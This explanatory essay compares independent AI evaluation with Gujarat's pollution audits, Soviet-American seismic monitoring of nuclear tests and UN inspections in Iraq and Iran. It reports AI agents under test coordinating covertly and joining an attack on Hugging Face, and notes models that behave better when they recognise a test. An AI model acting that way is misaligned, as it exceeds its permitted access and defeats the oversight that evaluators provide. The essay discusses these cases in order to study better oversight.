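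Duflo and colleagues argue that each reform would have been weak alone. Auditors could take a higher fee without doing more work if nobody checked their readings. With checks but no random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win business. The argument is plausible, but two years is a short trial, and the engineering colleges might eventually have begun colluding with the auditors they checked.

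### How developers choose and pay AI evaluators

AI developers mostly choose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's factories chose their auditors, and many can also choose not to use one. Safety testing depends on companies working voluntarily with outsiders, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

California and dozens of countries now want compulsory audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In July 2026 Illinois enacted a law requiring developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from January 2028 and publish summaries (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). But a developer that commissions its own audit will presumably pick the auditor, and factories in Gujarat got the reports they wanted even though audits there were compulsory.

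The market for AI evaluation has one advantage over Gujarat's audit market, because its leading evaluators are few and well known. Duflo and colleagues expect auditors to protect their reputations better in a concentrated market, but they add that recent American experience shows this is not enough without a regulator.

Some evaluators take no money from developers, but they all need access to models, which a developer can withhold as easily as a fee. Government testers have the same problem. Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's claim that it had fixed a weakness, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

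In September 2026 the heads of several leading developers called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. More than 100 researchers and practitioners responded by signing the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want each developer to admit several evaluators with different expertise. No developer should own or govern these evaluators or do other significant business with them, and their pay must not depend on what they find. The evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who do comparable work and be able to speak directly to the company's board.

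The signatories also want evaluators to keep full editorial control. A developer could ask for redactions only for a limited time and to protect things like trade secrets, privacy and public safety. It could not retaliate against an evaluator for reasonable but unflattering work, and the evaluator's funding should continue afterwards.

These conditions would prevent a developer from paying for a particular verdict, but it could still choose evaluators with a reputation for leniency. Admitting several evaluators would make a whitewash harder to arrange. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and a non-profit body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Gujarat's central pool is one such model.

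Developers have not yet met these standards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot announced in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

An investigation from the previous summer shows what a developer's terms can look like. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that about 1,200 agents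 that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI let them read the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and question nine of its researchers. The original plan was for two days and about 285 transcripts, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they revised their report substantially as a result. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use that model either.

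OpenAI also controlled the scope of the investigation. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions about events up to 13 July. They could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how training had produced the agents' behaviour or whether that behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

The investigators were free to describe the general terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. They reported that they had marked every important redaction, including one that concealed details of how the main model had been trained and used. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

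METR took no payment, but the investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They needed the models because three people could not read all the material in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, although other copies of Sol made up about 5% of the agents under investigation. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

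A commenter on the online forum LessWrong argued that *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* should not be called independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and could refuse to admit the investigators next time. That is a fair description of the terms, but the findings still have value. Although the investigators had a reason to be gentle, they reported that hundreds of agents had joined an attack.

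That argument is weaker here because OpenAI had already disclosed many of the details, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The subjects the investigators had agreed not to examine would have been a better test of their independence.

The table sets this investigation beside the other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator or auditor | Who pays | Who checks the work |
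|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | The regulator, but only as a formality |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, by lot | A central pool | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | The developer, within limits | Anyone, if pay does not depend on the findings | Other evaluators, who can publish disagreements |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models | OpenAI, by commenting before publication |

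### What a foreign government would still doubt

Suppose the health ministry's advice line runs on an American model, and an American evaluator that meets all the Forum's conditions declares the model safe. The ministry would have good reason to think the developer had not bought the verdict. It would know much less about the evaluator's relationship with the US government.

The conditions define independence as independence from AI companies. An evaluator could meet them even if all its donors and staff were American and American courts could order it to hand over its files. The conditions protect it against retaliation by a developer but don't address retaliation by a government. Washington's request that developers withhold new models from British testers suggests that this gap is real.

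The exception for security and public safety is another difficulty. It is sensible, because publishing a method for extracting dangerous drug doses would help people misuse the model. But the ministry may need to know that method to protect its callers, and the evaluator's home government may learn it first. A separate confidential report for governments that use the model would help, if the developer could not choose which governments received it.

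A suspicious reader may also look at who signed the letter. Many signatories work at American, Canadian or British institutions, and one is a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency. A ministry worried about espionage may see that kind of experience as a reason for caution, even though it is useful for testing AI and the signatories signed in a personal capacity.

Funding from donors raises a similar doubt. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI's dangers. Refusing developers' money does not address this criticism, and may make an evaluator more dependent on the donors critics object to.

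Brundage and colleagues ask that auditors be free of political as well as commercial influence, and they list international stability among the reasons for auditing. An auditor trusted by two rival states could confirm one side's safety claims to the other without handing over the developer's files. But each state would have to believe that the auditor would not leak its secrets or soften the findings, and an auditor based in one of the two countries would struggle to persuade the other.

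Disclosure would address more of these doubts if evaluators also reported what share of their income comes from each country, which government jobs their staff recently held, and whether any government can block publication. But it would not give the ministry an evaluator without such ties.

### A pooled international fund

Gujarat's reforms suggest a more ambitious answer, in which developers and governments from several blocs could pay into a fund that hires evaluators at a fixed fee and assigns them to models at random. A second evaluator would repeat a random fifth of the tests, and the fund would drop evaluators whose results repeatedly failed these checks. This would prevent developers from choosing lenient testers and any single donor from ending an evaluator's funding.

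Random assignment is harder to arrange between rival states than among factories in one Indian state. If a list had 12 evaluators, four American, four Chinese and four from elsewhere, a simple draw would assign a Chinese developer an American evaluator a third of the time, and Beijing would probably refuse to admit that evaluator. If each side could veto the other's evaluators, only the four from elsewhere could test models from both countries. Those four would have to do much of the testing, and they may be the least experienced.

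The fund could instead draw two evaluators for each model, one from the developer's own country and one from elsewhere, and publish both reports. Two reports that agreed would be more persuasive than either alone. Disagreement would be useful to a ministry with staff who could investigate why, though the experiments with US officials suggest that other ministries might treat it as grounds to ignore both reports.

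A government that could no longer choose the evaluator for a particular model would focus on the list of accredited certifiers and try to get friendly ones added. Repeat tests offer some protection. If the fund repeats a fifth of all tests, a certifier that wrongly passes five models has about a two-in-three chance of having at least one of them retested. Retesting helps only if the second evaluator is honest and the fund's governors are willing to remove a certifier that one of them sponsored. The OSCE's budget disputes show the risk of giving every member a veto.

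AI evaluators are also less interchangeable than Gujarat's auditors, who all measured the same pollutants by the same procedures. An expert in biological weapons may be unable to test medical advice in Amharic. The fund could draw evaluators from a separate list for each speciality. It could also assign them for several years at a time, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for work where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

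An accuracy bonus might do more harm than good for AI evaluators. Gujarat's auditors earned more when their readings matched the colleges', which was reasonable because both measured the same smoke. But an AI evaluator that found a serious fault the second evaluator missed would lose its bonus, even though it had done the better job. The fund could avoid this by having evaluators submit their evidence and paying for faults that others could reproduce from it. An investigation like METR's, which relied heavily on judgment, would be hard to score under either method.

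The hardest problem is compelling developers to be evaluated. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory that filed no audit, yet about three in ten factories under the new system did not file one. No international body has that power over AI developers, and any government could forbid its companies to admit the fund's evaluators. Taxing developers to pay for the fund would also need national laws. Local evaluators who took the fund's money might break foreign-funding laws like Russia's.

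Governments that buy AI models have some leverage. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audits into public procurement, and a group of governments could agree to buy only models that the fund had tested. A developer that wanted their business might then accept testing, but a few small countries might just end up with fewer suppliers. The governments would also have to act on bad results. Gujarat's dirtiest factories cleaned up because an accurate report could get their electricity cut off, and a developer has little reason to fix a fault if the ministry will renew its contract anyway.

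A cheaper start would be to pay only for repeat tests. Several ministries could hire evaluators from different countries to repeat a random sample of published tests on models that anyone can use, which would require no new treaty and little help from developers. Evidence from Gujarat tentatively suggests that this could improve the original tests as well. Auditors who had recently had a reading unexpectedly re-measured at one old-system factory then reported more accurately at others. Developers could still choose a lenient evaluator for the first test, but they would run a greater risk of public contradiction.

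## Soviet and American seismologists who monitored each other's nuclear tests

A fund that assigned AI evaluators at random would need rival states to let in each other's testers. The Soviet Union and the United States did something similar in the 1980s, when each suspected the other of bad faith over nuclear tests. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, arranged for American seismologists to put instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, with matching stations near the American site in Nevada.

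Seismometers can detect underground nuclear explosions from thousands of kilometres away. Instruments closer to the site can detect smaller explosions, but neither government had let the other install them on its territory. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections that the United States wanted in the early 1960s, which is why the 1963 test ban left out underground tests. In 1979 the Soviet Union accepted an American proposal for a US station in the Russian city of Obninsk, but the United States then backed out because of export controls it had imposed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

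### The 1986 agreement

In August 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped his country's nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. President Reagan refused, citing doubts about verification. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at NRDC, thought privately run stations would be "an effective way to call the bluff of both parties", as he put it in the Los Angeles Times' *Gear Put in Desert to Supply Data to Soviets*.

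Cochran put the idea to the Soviet Academy of Sciences in Moscow on 22 May 1986, and the Academy and NRDC signed an agreement six days later. Cochran (1987) recalls in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. American seismologists opened the first station on 9 July, and three were running by the end of August, each about 200 kilometres from the test site.

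American foundations and individual donors paid for the American side of the project. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) estimated that side's first-year cost at $2.4 million. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California lent most of the first instruments. The Soviet side drilled the boreholes, built the vaults and supplied power. Soviet and American scientists ran the Kazakh stations together and recorded the signals there. NRDC planned to send the Nevada recordings to Scripps, and agreed with the Academy to link all six stations and both countries' laboratories by computer.

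The Soviet military strongly opposed the project, according to Hoffman's *The Glasnost tours* (2010). To satisfy the military, the agreement let the Soviet side switch off the instruments if Soviet testing resumed. The Communist Party's leadership formally approved the stations only on 9 July, the day the first one opened. In *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), the CPSU Central Committee also told the party's propaganda department to promote the stations.

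The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. Before each test a military official flew to every station and sealed the instruments, and in the first few weeks the stations were off about half the time. Cochran argued that this did little harm, because the project was meant to show that such stations could catch secret tests. The shutdowns also gave NRDC advance notice of tests, which Moscow had never announced before. Cochran had a point, but the stations could not measure the explosions Washington was complaining about.

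The Reagan administration made it hard for the Soviet scientists to do their half of the work. It would let them visit the proposed Nevada sites only if they first watched an American nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the measuring method Washington preferred. Moscow refused, apparently because it did not want to seem to endorse the method. The Soviet seismologists got seven days in the United States, and in California they helped choose the sites from maps, slides and rock samples. A team from the University of Nevada installed the first instruments without them.

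So for more than a year the arrangement was reciprocal mainly on paper. It became more even in April 1988, when the two sides announced plans for joint explosions of up to 15 tons of TNT in Nevada, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists to Work Jointly at A-Test Site in Nevada*. They had already set off three chemical explosions together in Kazakhstan.

NRDC called itself an "honest broker", but it was campaigning for a test ban. On 8 August 1986 Representative Edward Markey showed the House of Representatives the project's first seismogram. *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025) describes how the House then voted to halt all but the smallest American tests for a year if the Soviet Union also held off. The measure was dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

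In the Los Angeles Times article *Seismology Experts*, one seismologist on the project said he wanted to distance himself from any political leanings NRDC might have. He strongly suspected that the Soviets had motives beyond science, but he still expected valuable results. His approach seems the right way to treat a partisan sponsor when scientists from both sides are watching the same instruments.

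### The dispute over 150 kilotons

A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country had ratified it, but both said they had observed it since 1976. US Air Force analysts reported Soviet tests well over the limit. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Reagan administration later accused Moscow publicly of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as fact.

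The argument was about how to convert the recordings into kilotons, and nobody seriously disputed the recordings themselves. Analysts first work out a magnitude from the size of the waves, using a logarithmic scale like the one for earthquakes. They then convert the magnitude into a yield with a formula based on past explosions of known size. The American formula came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the Soviet site, Semipalatinsk, is colder and transmits them better, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there.

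Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give published formulas for the two sites, with yield in kilotons and logarithms to base 10:

- Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log(yield)
- Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log(yield)

Suppose a Soviet test has a magnitude of 6.1. The Nevada formula gives a yield of 10^((6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81), or about 490 kilotons, which makes the test look more than three times too large. The Semipalatinsk formula gives 10^((6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75), or about 160 kilotons.

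American officials had good reason to know about this problem. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons (van der Vink and Paine 1993, *The Politics of Verification*). In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers accepted that Soviet magnitudes needed a correction, but they chose one about half the size the evidence suggested.

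Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, put the official correction at 0.2 magnitude units and the right one for Semipalatinsk at about 0.45. The table applies both corrections to the example. The government's formula was classified, so its estimates would have differed somewhat.

| How an analyst converts a magnitude of 6.1 | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| Nevada formula, no correction | 490 kilotons |
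| Nevada formula, after subtracting 0.2 | 280 kilotons |
| Nevada formula, after subtracting 0.45 | 140 kilotons |
| Semipalatinsk formula | 160 kilotons |

The reviewers had chosen the small correction because they did not want to underestimate Soviet bombs. That caution makes sense for a military planner, but it can make a legal test look like a violation. The people reading the accusation did not necessarily know that the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

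Evernden and Marsh also checked the correction against surface waves, which the hot rock hardly affects. For 33 Soviet tests, the uncorrected Nevada formula gave yields three to four times larger than the surface waves did. Correcting by 0.45 made the two methods agree for Semipalatinsk.

Even then, the estimates for five large Soviet tests were between 155 and 195 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit. Evernden and Marsh thought that local rock or small errors in the formula could explain this. Van der Vink and Paine add that all the Soviet estimates were within the scatter expected if no test had exceeded the limit. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. This does not prove that every Soviet test was legal, but it leaves only a very weak case for Soviet cheating.

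Many of the administration's critics wanted a test ban. Paine, for instance, had worked on the 1986 House measure as an aide to Markey, as he recalls in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History*. But the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons and needed to test them, had no obvious reason to clear Moscow. It is therefore significant that the laboratory had read the seismic evidence much as Evernden and Marsh did.

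The Kazakh stations helped even though they were switched off during Soviet tests, because they could record American ones. A wave loses as much strength going from Nevada to Kazakhstan as it does going the other way. The US government knew the size of its own bombs, so analysts could use the Kazakh recordings to work out how much strength the waves lost and correct the Soviet signals that reached Nevada. Cochran reported that the early results were consistent with Soviet compliance. These results added to a case that seismologists had been making since the early 1970s, so the stations did not settle the dispute alone.

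### AI tests calibrated on one country's models

An AI evaluator can make the same mistake even with accurate scores. Suppose an American institute finds that American models scoring above 60% on a written hacking test can usually break into a practice computer network. A Chinese model then scores 65%, and the institute reports that this model can break into networks too. But the Chinese model may have trained on similar written questions and be much worse at the practical task. Testing it only in English could instead lead the institute to underestimate its ability.

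The remedy is to give several models from each country both the written test and the practical one, and see whether models with the same written score perform similarly in practice. An institute can start by trying its scale on a domestic model that differs from the ones it was built on, just as the Alaskan explosion exposed the fault in the Nevada formula without Soviet help. The institute should also state which way it leans when it is unsure. If it overstates danger as a precaution and doesn't say so, a foreign government will be inclined to see hostility.

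### The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment

CORRTEX, the American alternative to seismology, uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. The Reagan administration said the result would be accurate to within about 30%. Soviet experts replied that the method depends on knowing the rock and the exact position of the bomb, which a cheating host could misreport. Van der Vink and Paine note that misjudging the distance by one metre could shift the estimate by 50 kilotons.

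CORRTEX also cannot detect secret tests, because someone has to install the cable beforehand. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that some in the government saw this as an advantage, since work on CORRTEX took time away from negotiating a complete ban. The institutions that judged whether a ban could be verified also wanted to keep testing.

In 1987 Soviet and American weapons scientists met in Geneva and designed an experiment to compare the methods, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Each country would explode one bomb at its own site while the other's team measured the explosion with its own equipment. The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August 1988 and the Semipalatinsk one on 14 September.

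The Nevada result embarrassed the American side. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had put the yield at between 155 and 163 kilotons, over the legal limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS said that Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, which was under it. American officials, who had been slower to allow for measurement errors when the tests were Soviet, insisted that this test was within the limit. They were probably right, because a 140-kiloton bomb could easily produce those CORRTEX readings if the method was accurate to within 30%.

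It is harder to say how much NRDC helped bring about the experiment. The two governments had their own reasons for it, and Reagan had been offering CORRTEX demonstrations since before the first Kazakh station opened. But the private project had shown that American scientists could work near a Soviet test site without disaster, which must have made it easier for Moscow to accept the official visit.

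The experiment led to an agreement. The new treaty rules allowed both methods and gave them equal weight, and the US Senate approved ratification in September 1990. By then the Bush administration had stopped calling violations "likely". But outsiders could not check the results, because the US government kept the data classified even though the Soviet government did not object to publication. Cochran (1990) complained in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* that this hampered independent research.

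In 1988 a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey took over the private stations' work with government money. They planned about 20 stations in the Soviet Union, and a similar number in the United States sent data to Moscow. According to Cochran, a year of this network cost a fraction of what a single CORRTEX measurement in the Soviet Union did.

### Shared data under the test-ban treaty

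The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 extended this approach to the whole world. It provides for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, designed to detect explosions of about one kiloton and above (NSF 1996). Other stations detect sound in the sea and the air or sample the air for radioactive particles. The plan has 321 stations and 16 laboratories in total, spread across 89 countries, and most are now working.

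The stations send their data to the treaty organisation in Vienna, which passes the raw recordings and its own analysis to any member that wants them. Well over a hundred countries have set up national data centres to receive them. The organisation gives these centres software, training and in some cases computers, so that a country with few seismologists can do some of the analysis itself. The treaty leaves it to the member states, rather than the organisation, to judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

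Members reach their own conclusions. After North Korea's test in September 2017, South Korea estimated the yield at 50 kilotons, using a magnitude from its own instruments. Japan first estimated 70 kilotons, then raised that to 160 after the Vienna organisation increased its magnitude estimate to 6.1. The Semipalatinsk formula also gives 160 kilotons for that magnitude. The two governments' estimates differed by a factor of three, but nobody had to rely on a rival's word that North Korea had tested a bomb.

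The system is weaker when a powerful member is the suspect. By February 2025, 178 countries had ratified the treaty, but it was not in force because it still lacked nine required ratifications, including that of the United States. China, which has signed but never ratified the treaty, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023, both host monitoring stations. Until the treaty takes effect, nobody can demand an on-site inspection, and sending data is in practice voluntary. China's stations stopped sending data in 2018 and resumed in August 2019. That same month, several Russian air-sampling stations stopped sending data after a deadly explosion at a missile test site.

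Very small explosions can also be too weak to identify. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test in June 2020, citing a signal from one of the network's stations in Kazakhstan, and China denied it. The organisation confirmed that the station had recorded two tiny events 12 seconds apart, but said they were too small for it to identify the cause from those data alone. The shared recordings could not resolve the accusation, but they let other countries examine it, which a classified American estimate would not have done.

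A similar body for AI would send every member the models' answers and the scoring software, train ministry staff to use them, and leave each government to decide whether a model was safe enough. A government that distrusted the body's judgment could then rely on its own, but a ministry with too few engineers would probably still copy an ally's verdict.

### Why explosions are easier to monitor than AI models

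Seismic waves cross borders, so Norway could record Soviet tests from its own territory, and a country that refuses to host a station cannot stop its neighbours from recording its tests. A model on a company's servers gives off no signal that other countries can record. The nearest equivalent among AI models is one that anyone can download, which a sceptical government can test without the developer's permission.

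AI models also differ from bombs in that some can recognise a test and behave better than they would in ordinary use, so even a tester with full access may get a misleading result. A developer can hide an ability by training a model to refuse certain requests, and a user may later find a way round the refusal. Nuclear states can hide tests too, for example by exploding a small bomb in a large cavern to muffle it, but a cavern big enough to muffle a large explosion would be very difficult to dig in secret.

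Seismologists also agree on what they are trying to measure. They argued for years about how to convert seismic magnitudes into explosive yields, but "150 kilotons" meant the same in Moscow and Washington, and a bomb of known size could settle which formula was better. There is no comparable unit for how dangerous an AI model is. Two governments could accept every score and still disagree about whether a model is safe if it gives bad medical advice once in a thousand answers.

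Seismograms are fairly safe to share. They show the rough location and size of an explosion but little about how the bomb works, and the same data help countries study earthquakes. A full record of an AI test can be riskier to share because it may contain working instructions for an attack or questions from a held-out benchmark. An AI version of the Vienna system could share its scoring methods and most ordinary answers with every member, but it would need separate rules for the most dangerous results.

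## UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, and AI tests that protect secrets

The seismometers in Kazakhstan and Nevada revealed little about how either country's bombs worked. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq needed to see much more, so they entered military bases, read documents and questioned scientists. Inspectors with that much access also learn things an enemy would like to know, and in 1999 newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to spy.

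### How UNSCOM depended on governments

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. It set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy them, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with Iraq's nuclear programme. Many people expected the job to take about a year, but the inspections lasted until 1998.

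UNSCOM had inspectors in Iraq within weeks but no regular budget, so it borrowed most of what it needed. Governments lent it nearly all its staff and went on paying them. The United States supplied a U-2 spy plane, painted in UN colours, and governments provided satellite pictures with their own interpretations. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, by UNSCOM's successor UNMOVIC, acknowledges that this arrangement had advantages. Many countries sent their best experts, at least in the early years, and only a few states had people who knew how to make biological or chemical weapons in bulk.

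UNSCOM's inspectors supervised the destruction of many chemical weapons and found enough evidence of a biological programme to make Iraq admit to parts of it. But Iraq complained that UNSCOM was more interested in gathering intelligence than in disarmament, and for a time barred American inspectors. Iraq was also deceiving the inspectors about its weapons, which made the complaint easy to dismiss.

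### The spying reports of 1999

On 6 January 1999, the Boston Globe article *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) reported that American agents working under UN cover had listened in on the units guarding Saddam Hussein. The Washington Post ran a similar story the same day. According to the reports, the information had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes on Iraq in December 1998.

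American officials confirmed part of this. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* explains that the United States had, at UNSCOM's request, installed equipment to intercept coded radio messages. The United States gave UNSCOM's leaders the messages relevant to banned weapons and kept others for itself. Lippman and Goshko's *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (1999) reports that officials called this extra intelligence a by-product of the inspections and blamed Iraq, because the same security services guarded both Saddam Hussein and the hidden weapons. That may well be true, but it also means Iraq could not have let UNSCOM search thoroughly for weapons without putting its leader at risk.

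A second Washington Post report, on 2 March, described an operation that was harder to excuse. In 1996 American technicians had installed a system to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. The newspaper's sources said that the technicians had also hidden antennas in the system to pick up messages between Iraqi commanders. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, notes that this operation had nothing to do with banned weapons and that UNSCOM reportedly did not know about it. The UN secretary-general and both of UNSCOM's chairmen denied knowing about it. The White House would not say whether UNSCOM had been told, but insisted that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM (CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*).

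Inspections had already ended when the reports appeared. Iraq had stopped them in August 1998, and UNSCOM had pulled its staff out just before the December air strikes. But the reports made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished, and UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, who was already unpopular with some members of the Security Council, said he would not seek another term. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

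An AI evaluator could end up in UNSCOM's position without knowing it. If the evaluator runs its tests on computers lent by a government, it cannot be sure that nobody else is reading the results.

### What UNMOVIC changed

The table compares the two commissions, using UNMOVIC's own account.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Lent and paid by governments | Employed by the UN |
| Training | Three days for chief inspectors, none for the others | Several weeks for everyone |
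| Money | Donations and frozen Iraqi assets, with 0.8% of Iraq's oil revenue from 1996 | Iraqi oil revenue from the start |
| Satellite pictures | Almost all from governments | Mostly bought from companies |
| Intelligence | Close cooperation with a few governments | Governments could supply it but got none in return |

UNSCOM began receiving the oil money in 1996, the same year the American technicians reportedly hid their antennas. This income did not protect UNSCOM from spying, because it still relied on a government for equipment and for people to install it.

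UNMOVIC had new rules on staff and intelligence. Its chairman, Hans Blix, submitted a plan in April 2000 (United Nations (2000)) that made most staff UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. Only Blix and one office could receive intelligence from governments, and it had to flow "one-way only", to UNMOVIC. Staff could still ask for clarification or say what kind of information would help. This was sensible, but a government could learn something about the inspectors' plans from these requests.

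These rules had drawbacks. UNMOVIC accepts that governments may have held back some intelligence because they got no feedback on what they shared. It also kept only about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff. It was not fully independent either, since it still used American and French reconnaissance planes free of charge.

UNMOVIC believed that drawing inspectors from many countries made it impossible for Iraq to accuse every team of having a hidden agenda. But Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years and admitted its inspectors in November 2002, when American forces were gathering in the Gulf. The threat of invasion probably influenced that decision more than the staffing rules did.

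### Why the inspectors' findings did not prevent the war

Between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. On 7 March Blix told the Security Council that checking Iraq's disarmament would take months, rather than weeks or years (United Nations). The inspectors left on 18 March, and the American-led invasion began the next day.

By then they had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its weapons of mass destruction programmes, according to the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003). The IAEA had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme either. Iraq had worked on banned missiles while the inspectors were away, but the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

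UNMOVIC's reforms mainly addressed Iraq's fear that the inspectors were working for Washington. They did much less to persuade Washington that inspectors could find well-hidden weapons. Suppose a government is 90% sure that a country has hidden weapons. If it thinks the inspectors would find them nine times out of ten, a search that finds nothing should lower its estimate to about 47%. If it thinks they would find them only half the time, its estimate should fall only to about 82%. Two governments can therefore read the same report, both believe the inspectors are honest and still disagree about whether the weapons exist.

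Iraq secretly destroyed many of its weapons in the 1990s, along with the records, so it could not later prove to inspectors that the weapons were gone. In June 2003 Blix warned against assuming either that missing weapons still existed or that Iraq had ended every programme it had failed to account for (UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003)). An AI developer that deletes its training records could likewise struggle to disprove a rival's later accusation that it had secretly built a hacking model.

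None of this shows that better inspections would have prevented the war. By late 2002 war already seemed inevitable to the inspectors, and evidence may not sway a government that has decided to act.

### Iran's dispute with the IAEA

The IAEA now faces accusations like those that damaged UNSCOM. In June 2025 Iran announced that it had obtained secret Israeli documents. A semi-official Iranian news agency said they proved that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, had followed Israel's orders. Iran also alleged that he had given Israel details of nuclear sites and the names of scientists (Fair Observer). The documents Iran first published are weak evidence for these charges. They were mainly the personal correspondence of Israel's envoy to the agency and did not seem to deal directly with Grossi, according to *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*,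 from the Israeli news site Ynetnews.

Grossi complained in turn that Iran had secretly obtained and studied confidential IAEA documents (Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025)). If he was right, Iran had itself shown that a determined state could get the agency's secrets.

On 13 June Israel attacked Iran, and the United States later joined in bombing Iranian nuclear sites. IAEA inspectors had checked Iran's most highly enriched uranium a few days earlier but have not seen it since, although the agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the agency puts the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms. Grossi has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. The agency also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment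 plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the war. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing began.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. In June a 14-point memorandum on ending that war raised hopes that inspections would resume, and Grossi said they would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). By 19 November inspectors had not returned to the sites bombed in 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that their only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian uranium. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

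Iran replied that blaming it for the lack of monitoring was blaming the victim (PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). It told the IAEA that inspection talks could not proceed while President Trump was threatening its nuclear facilities. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep its work confidential. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections of the bombed sites unless it condemned the attacks. He insisted that the suspension was a wartime security measure and had nothing to do with secrecy (Rahman, *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, 2026).

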